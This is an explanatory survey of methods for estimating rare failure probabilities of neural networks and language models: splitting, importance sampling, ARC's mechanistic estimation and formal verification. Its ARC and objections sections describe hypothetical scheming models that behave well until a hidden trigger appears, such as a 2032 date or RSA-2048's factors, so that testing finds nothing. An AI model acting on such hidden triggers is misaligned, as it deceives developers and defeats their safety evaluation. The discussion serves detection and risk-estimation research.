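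The share kept does not have to be a tenth. A smaller share requires fewer levels but more cases in each. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) finds that any share between 0.1 and 0.3 is about equally efficient.

### Why the real error is larger

If all the cases were independent, each level would contribute (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Seven levels would contribute 0.063, so the relative error would be about 25%. Direct sampling needs about 160 million runs to reach the same error.

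But the cases in a chain resemble each other. A chain that rejects most changes is mostly copies, so its ten cases provide little more information than one. If this quadrupled the variance of every level after the first, the error would rise from 25% to 47%. The levels also affect each other, because each one starts from the cases that survived the previous one. If the errors at all seven levels were always in the same direction, they would add up to 66%, even without any correlation within chains.

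Beck and Zuev estimate that subset simulation is about 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the sampled cases were independent, the factor would be about 3,400, so correlation between them removes roughly three-quarters of the advantage. Dependence between levels also biases the estimate, but *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) considers this bias negligible next to the random error. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* notes that there are few theoretical results outside the idealised case of independent samples. In practice, repeating the whole procedure from fresh starting cases shows how much the estimates vary.

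Tied scores cause a different error. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cases share the highest score, so no threshold can separate the worst tenth. If a program keeps all 300 but still multiplies by a tenth, that level alone makes the estimate three times too low. Multiplying by the actual share avoids this, but the score still gives the chains no basis for ranking the 300 cases by how close they are to failure.

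### Image classifiers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks to estimate how often a small random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Their score was the classifier's output for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its output for the right one. The score is positive exactly when the classifier mislabels the image, and it shows how close each image came to being mislabeled.

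They first tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact proof methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail. Direct sampling, with 10 billion runs per property, found no failures for the 8 properties that fail most rarely. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Its results also agreed with those of direct sampling wherever direct sampling was feasible, including on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

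This accuracy required long chains. On the collision network, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 cases per level and updated each one 1,000 times, which is 10 million runs per level. At those settings, the assistant's seven levels would take about 60 million runs instead of 6,400. A small network can do that many runs with little compute, but a large language model can't.

The method also needs a stopping rule, because the thresholds would rise forever if the failure were impossible. Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of zero. They warn that this may miss failures that an attacker could find deliberately.

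In another experiment, they trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand small changes to its images. After about 20 rounds of this training, the classifier began to fail more often under larger changes. A developer who measured only failures under small changes would have missed this.

### Random prompts for language models

Text is harder to change gradually than an image, and nobody knows the probability of every prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by constructing their own prompt distribution. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with a vector of 200 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose probabilities are known exactly.

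RARETRAP then uses the embeddings of a small language model, the surrogate, to turn this vector into text. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, RARETRAP applies a fixed random rotation to the vector, maps the result into the surrogate's embedding space, and picks the nearest token. A small change to the vector may therefore change only a few tokens. The procedure does not ensure that the 40 tokens form a sentence.

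The prompts go to the model under test, and RARETRAP needs only its answers. The researchers measured two behaviours that waste computing resources: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They scored repetition as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct, and counted scores of at least 0.99 as extreme.

They stopped early if at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the behaviour. Otherwise they used 1,000 cases per level and kept a tenth of them. The table shows the results for the ten open models. Every model received one set of prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For the second set, eight models served as their own surrogate, and the two marked with an asterisk used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

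| Model | Long answers, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Long answers, second set | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Repetition, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B* | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.088% |
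| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.041% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning* | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

The prompt distribution matters as much as the model in many rows. Changing the surrogate alters the estimates by up to a factor of 59, which Eshra and colleagues describe as up to two orders of magnitude. It also changes which models look better. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produces fewer long answers than Mistral-7B-Instruct on one set of prompts and far more on the other. The researchers call their results controlled reference measures and caution against reading them as rates in real use.

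They also tested two closed models for long answers, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 1.3% at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. In nearly all of those answers, hidden reasoning used up the budget and the user would have received no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 0.034% at high reasoning effort, and 6,000 tokens with a probability of 0.023% at medium effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, so these estimates apply to the model and the filter together.

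To check the method, Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the open-model estimates five times each. Each average fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range these checks covered, and none of their estimates is below 10⁻⁴. At such rates, splitting saves little over direct sampling. For example, if the failure probability is 0.4%, 2,800 direct runs would contain about 11 failures, giving an estimate with a typical relative error of 30%.

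Estimates from single runs can be less accurate than the averages suggest. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.39%, but a later experiment estimated the probability of at least 32,768 tokens at 0.76%. Any answer that reaches 32,768 tokens has also reached 20,000, so on the same prompts the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Unless the second experiment used new random rotations, at least one estimate was far from the true value, even though the formula for independent cases gives an error of about 14% for each.

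Ties were also a problem, because different vectors can produce the same prompt and different answers can have the same length. When the researchers used vectors of 100 numbers for Qwen3-14B, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. The second level made no progress, but the formula would still have multiplied the probability estimate by a tenth. The researchers reported no probability for that run, and their program does not yet correct for ties.

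### Three other ladders towards failure

RARETRAP works towards failure through complete answers to changing prompts. Three other methods from 2026 use a different kind of intermediate step.

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the prompt fixed and copies partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose a model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to turn harmful. The program replaces those ten, whose combined weight is 0.01, with 500 copies that each have a weight of 0.00002. It also reduces the other 990 answers to 500. The model then continues each answer by random sampling. If 50 of the copies made from the ten end in harm and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of harm is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. In practice, the program regroups and copies the answers many times as they grow.

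The estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the partial answers, but a poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that wrote toxic stories with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, as measured by direct sampling. When they grouped the partial stories at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story. Grouping by a toxicity classifier's score was less efficient than direct sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will end. Grouping first by the model's internal activity and later by the toxicity score was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

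That is a modest gain. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from this combined grouping was within 5% of the direct estimate, but a single run of 14,336 samples still had a typical error of about 160%. The direct estimate is itself uncertain by nearly 30% because it rests on about 13 toxic stories.

Weighted Ensemble's advantage was clearer when the researchers widened their definition of toxicity and reused the old samples. Its estimates were off by at most 14%, while those from two importance-sampling methods, including Angell and colleagues', were about 60% too low.

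Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCARCE* that the main obstacle to subset simulation is writing a good severity score by hand. Their method, also called SCARCE, learns the score from labelled examples. It converts each case into a list of numbers, using either a specially trained network or the internal activity of an existing one, and scores the case by how close it lies to the known failures. On misread handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation with a tuned score.

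They also applied it to jailbreaks, using the internal activity of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They simulated a population of users in which a chosen fraction were attackers. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

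Being close to known failures is not the same as failing, so SCARCE corrects its estimate for this difference:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. If the probability of a high score is 10⁻⁶, precision is 50% and recall is 80%, the estimated probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 / 0.8 = 6.25 × 10⁻⁷. But measuring precision and recall requires labelled failures in realistic proportions, which a developer studying a failure at 10⁻⁷ does not have. SCARCE also has a statistical guarantee, but it only limits overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates.

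In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample complete answers from a series of increasingly skewed distributions. They skew each distribution by multiplying the probability of each answer by e^(−λφ), where φ is the answer's score and λ sets the strength and direction of the skew. To generate a sample, they cut an existing answer at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They are more likely to accept the new version if its score has moved in the desired direction. They then combine the samples from all the distributions and use importance weights to remove the skew.

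They tried this on a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using a formula for reading difficulty as one of their scores. With about the same number of generated tokens as direct sampling, they measured densities orders of magnitude lower. For some of the rarest values, however, doubling the length of the chains changed the estimate by nearly its own size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of these results. Many of the outputs that scored as hardest to read were strings of repeated syllables, which the formula treats as very long words.

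### Failures that give no warning

All these methods need a way to tell which cases are closer to failure. Suppose the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names, and the score is 1 for the wrong drug and 0 for the right one. All 1,000 cases in the first level would almost certainly score 0, so the tester would have no basis for choosing a hundred of them. Dorman and colleagues recommend replacing such a score with one that varies smoothly and correlates with the failure.

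A tester who can see the model's probabilities can sometimes use them to measure how close an answer came to failure. Even when the assistant names the right drug, it gives the wrong name some probability, which the tester can use like the margin in Webb and colleagues' image tests. This is harder for failures that can be worded in many ways or that develop over a long conversation.

The score doesn't have to rise smoothly. In RARETRAP's runs on Qwen3-14B, the thresholds for answer length went from 440 tokens to 645 and then to 20,000. Prompts that produced slightly long answers were evidently closer to ones that produced endless answers, although few answers had lengths in between.

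Like a proposal distribution, a smooth score can lead the search towards one kind of failure and miss others. Chains that start from slightly exaggerated doses may never produce a misplaced decimal point, and repeated runs would then agree on an estimate that is too low. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* points out that the standard algorithm assumes the intermediate regions gradually take on the shape of the failure region.

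The evidence on real harms covers only fairly common ones. Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods, but direct sampling put those probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Wang and colleagues studied real jailbreak techniques in an artificial mix of users. The other experiments used stand-ins for serious harm: mislabelled images, toxic children's stories, hard-to-read text, and answers that waste computing power. None of the language-model studies checked an estimate of real harm near the assistant's 10⁻⁷.

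A developer can test a score on a milder failure before relying on it for a rare one. If the assistant recommends 1.2 times the correct dose in one conversation in 1,000, the developer can measure that rate directly to within about 10% by running 100,000 conversations. If a staged estimate of the same rate doesn't match, the staged estimate for double doses is probably wrong too.

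## Estimating from inside the network

The sampling methods described so far all need some runs that end in failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, wants estimates that don't depend on finding such a run. It uses the term "low probability estimation" for estimating a failure probability that is too small for direct sampling.

### Triggers that no search will find

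ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests what to do. It must never suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developer has a "catastrophe detector" that can check a suggestion for such harm, but running it on every suggestion after release would cost too much. The developer therefore needs to estimate before release how likely the assistant is to make a suggestion the detector would flag.

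A search for bad suggestions could fail if the assistant behaves well until it receives some signal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives and misbehaves only once it is 2032. A red team could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

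*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) describes a harder case from cryptography, in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the hash as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

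Similar reasoning might work for a failure that requires several conditions. Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only when 20 measurements of it are all too large, and each is too large in one case in 100. If the measurements are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A search would never find an example, but someone who understood the network well enough could still calculate this probability.

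ARC doesn't need such estimates to be precise, because even a rough one could be enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for its signal to misbehave, whereas a benign one is very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident.

### Four estimators on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared methods on trained language models with one, two and four layers. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer's activations determine the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

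The researchers generated prompts in eight ways, for example from random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew every token independently. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the model producing a particular target token next. For each model and type of prompt, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. The measured probabilities are rough at the low end, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

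Two of the methods use importance sampling guided by gradients. A gradient shows how much the target's logit would change if a different token were at a given position in the prompt. The simpler sampler chooses the token at each position independently, favoring tokens that raise the target's logit, so it cannot represent combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. The other sampler starts with a whole prompt and replaces one token at a time, spending more time on prompts that give the target a high logit.

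The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation: they fit a distribution to activations or logits from ordinary runs and extend it into the tail. The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a normal curve to these gaps and reads off the chance that the gap closes. The more sophisticated version is quadratic logit decomposition, which works as follows:

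1. Run the model on n prompts and record the final activations of each run, as a vector.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates have equal spread and no correlation. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the model output the target token, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
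5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Report the share of synthetic vectors for which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic cases. Hilton compares it to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and adding a blue triangle and a red circle to the set of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains how the program can avoid checking the combinations one at a time. The program sorts the values of *a*, then solves a set of inequalities for each *b* to find how many values of *a* would produce the target.

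Suppose the assistant's model names the wrong drug only when *a* and *b* are both large enough, and each is large enough in one conversation in 3,162. If the two are independent, the model names the wrong drug in one conversation in 10 million. Among 65,536 recorded vectors, about 21 have a large enough *a* and about 21 have a large enough *b*. Pairing every recorded *a* with every recorded *b* gives 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, of which about 430 are failures. The estimated failure probability is therefore 10⁻⁷, with a typical error of about 30%. Direct sampling with the same number of runs has a 99% chance of finding no failures.

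The gain depends on both parts contributing. If *a* alone had to reach a value that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the recorded vectors would probably contain no such value, and recombining them could not create one. Wu and Hilton chose the direction in step 3 partly because it seemed to make the two parts contribute roughly equally.

The estimate also depends on *a* and *b* being independent. Suppose that when *b* is large, *a* is also large 1% of the time. The assistant would then name the wrong drug about 32 times a day instead of once, but the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁷, because recombining the parts discards any link between them. This link would probably not show up in the data, because the sample has an 81% chance of containing no vector in which both parts are large, and such rare coincidences barely affect the overall correlation. Whitening doesn't solve the problem because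 it only removes correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together.

In the experiment, both importance samplers beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant. The simpler sampler did better on the smaller models and the prompt-walking sampler did better on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied considerably between types of prompt.

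This is evidence that some methods can extract useful information about probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ from a trained language model, though a very small one. The prompts were strings of unrelated tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could filter it out. Wu and Hilton point out that failure can be defined more broadly. For example, a second model could check the output for buggy code, but they did not test such a case.

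### Scoring an estimate of zero

The ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored errors. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Because only the ratio matters, a tenfold error gets the same penalty at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance samplers return zero whenever they find no prompt that triggers the target.

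To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton first replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b. They chose the constants a, b and c that gave the best score against the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer who needs an estimate would not have the true probabilities, so the adjusted scores make methods whose estimates fall to zero look better than they are.

Their replacement needs no adjustment. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, the penalty is

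∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When ε = 0, α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score, and α = 1.5 penalises underestimates and overestimates equally. The table shows penalties for ε = 0, rescaled so that they depend only on the ratio of p to q.

| Estimate | Penalty, α = 2 | Penalty, α = 1.5 |
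|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |

With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, estimating zero when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ gives a penalty of about 30.

They also introduced an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the rescaled activations, draws a population of vectors from it and scores each one by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The rest works like ordinary splitting, except that activations, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts, and the tester doesn't need to know how likely each prompt is.

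However, the result applies to the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of activations that real prompts produce. The default version also treats the rescaled coordinates as independent, so it shares some of the weakness of quadratic logit decomposition. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on prompts made of hexadecimal digits, to a poor fit in the tails.

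On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best method depended on how heavily the score penalized overestimates and underestimates. With equal penalties, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which mainly penalizes underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token.

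Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, while a developer who can't tolerate many false alarms may prefer splitting. The overestimates are not a reliable safety margin, though, because they come from a wrong assumption about independence. In the drug example, the same assumption makes the estimate 32 times too low.

### Estimates deduced from the weights

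Quadratic logit decomposition still runs the model thousands of times and examines only its last layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the larger aim of producing a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, a simple structural argument puts its average output at zero, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structural argument connects those hundred inputs to the rest.

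Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each true once in a million cases, a tester can measure them separately with about 3 million runs in total and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure, about as long as the network or shorter, that would let a mechanistic estimator match sampling. An estimator matches sampling if its average squared error is no larger than sampling's when both use about the same amount of compute. ARC expects mechanistic estimators to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. The explanation would be in a formal language, and people might not be able to understand it. ARC hopes that a program could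 build it while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training.

One early idea was to describe each layer's activations by a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, and calculate the next layer's distribution from it. ARC considers this fundamentally flawed. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer, compute it again in the next, and check whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that models each layer separately doesn't represent how the first answer depends on the input, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates that they agree half of the time.

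### Wide random networks

The flaw matters less in a network with random weights, where such coincidences are unlikely. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is ARC's clearest success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers estimated the average output of a particular random network over normally distributed inputs.

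The average output of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate. If the input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

In deeper layers, the inputs are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm also tracks how far they depart from normal. It uses cumulants, which summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and those of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, has four steps:

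1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants with an exact rule.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a series of polynomials, keep the most important terms and calculate the new cumulants from those.
4. At the end, report the first-order cumulants as the average outputs.

Small departures from normality can greatly change tail probabilities. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the distribution is slightly skewed, with a third-order cumulant of 0.3, the usual first correction raises this estimate to about 0.0031.

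Tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so the program can safely drop their small terms. A neuron's variance does not shrink, so the researchers separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When they left out this adjustment and one other, the error stopped falling with width.

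They proved that for a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a given small error in time proportional to n, while direct sampling takes time proportional to n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and about the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once the order reached four.

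For the rare-event test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error below 30%. Direct sampling would need about 6 million runs for that precision, roughly 1,100 times as much computation. Down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, the algorithm beat every other method tested.

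The algorithm uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but it often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. A more serious problem is that useful networks are trained, and training can make particular high-order cumulants important that the algorithm would drop. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating that advice at each training step, but describes this as much harder than handling random weights.

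*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, shows how much harder this is. One of the networks has only 432 parameters, compared with billions in a language model, and ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on it with a mechanistic estimate.

### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that the programme will succeed. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers how to estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response can reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no prospect of adding up their probabilities. He also counts Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach, because importance sampling performed best.

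ARC agrees that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. But it argues that estimates can still be good enough. One example is a random logical formula made of 100 clauses, each of which a random setting of the variables satisfies with probability 7/8. It may be infeasible to determine whether any setting satisfies every clause. But for a typical random formula, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a random setting satisfies them all.

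That estimate would be badly wrong if someone had picked the formula because it was easy to satisfy. Training picks a network's weights in a similar way, so ARC wants the estimator to follow the training process and use the same information. ARC often describes the goal as knowing as much as the model does. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still can't explain what this means.

He also points to correlations that exist in the world but not in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. Multiplying the three rates, as if the properties were independent, gives 8 × 10⁻¹². But if abusive users tend to write prompts with all three properties, the true rate could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. ARC replies that if the model has learned such a correlation,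 the estimator should find it in the weights, and if the model hasn't, the estimator doesn't need to know more than the model does.

Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable for detecting a scheming model, but not for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model has no particular reason to learn how often users will accidentally trigger its mistakes. An estimator could meet the standard and still miss most of what determines how often the assistant gives a lethal dose.

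A scheming model could also choose a trigger that testers can't produce. For example, an AI might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has yet factorised. The correct factors are extremely unlikely under any distribution of prompts that testers can write down, so even a perfect estimator would give a risk close to zero. Matolcsi credits this example to Paul Christiano, who designed ARC's theoretical agenda.

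Hilton has two partial replies. Testers can randomise details they can't get right, such as the name of a future president, so that at least some of the prompts are convincing. They may also be able to describe a distribution without producing examples from it, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Someone who suspected the RSA-2048 trigger could likewise specify prompts that contain the number's factors without knowing them.

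Neither reply helps with a trigger that nobody suspects. ARC accepts this and hopes to detect such triggers by using any information the model contains about its future inputs. Matolcsi objects that extracting a deceptive model's beliefs is the problem ARC started with, and he doesn't see how calculating distributions of activations would help. He is more hopeful about using simpler estimates as a training signal, if the model can't learn to lower the estimate while remaining dangerous.

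Estimates based on weights are also harder to make because most products contain more than one network. ARC's framework can treat a model and its grader as a single larger network, and could also include a filter if the developer has its code, but it can't include the web. Matolcsi notes that if ChatGPT can search while it writes, the probability also depends on what the search finds. ARC's usual answer is again that the estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model.

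Cumulant propagation starts from a mathematical formula for the inputs, but the assistant's 10 million daily conversations with users are also available only as samples. Wu and colleagues list inputs of this kind among the key challenges still to solve.

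## Proofs and certificates of worst-case behaviour

Every method described so far estimates how often a product fails. A proof can show that the product does not fail on any input in a stated set, which is the kind of worst-case bound described in the first section. The search for such proofs is called neural network verification.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that every output must have. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level in each colour value, and the property might be that the classifier still labels the image "stop sign". A small 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so this set contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, too many to test one by one.

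A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. It may run out of time before doing either, which is not evidence of a failure.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Interval propagation calculates the range of each quantity in turn:

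1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each term lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

The true maximum is 2. If both sums are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2. The computed bound of 4 is valid but loose, because interval propagation treats the two occurrences of x₂ as independent. To reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first sum and −1 in the second.

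Splitting the range of x₂ at zero tightens the bound. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. With k equal pieces, the bound is 2 + 2/k, which approaches 2 as k grows but never reaches it. Four pieces give a bound of 2.5, and twenty give 2.1.

In branch and bound, the verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the set and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts where it has proved the property and keeps splitting the others.

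Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for 3,072 colour values gives more than 10⁹⁰⁰. For networks with many inputs, verifiers often split on neurons instead, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear, and in the example the four cases give the exact maximum of 2. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so the verifier needs bounds tight enough to discard most of them early.

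Linear formulas give tighter bounds than plain ranges. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Adding this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

This proves that y is at most 3 without any splitting, because x₂ cancels. The technique is known as linear bound propagation.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but that they work well in practice.

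### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

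The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
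| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network but only 61.5% of those for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Language models are also transformers, an architecture with more kinds of nonlinear operation than a plain ReLU network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer problems and removed images that were easy to verify or easy to attack, so the 61.5% is not an average for all vision transformers. The team had also reduced the transformers to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

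Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is doubtful because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems, and the transformer set has few if any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

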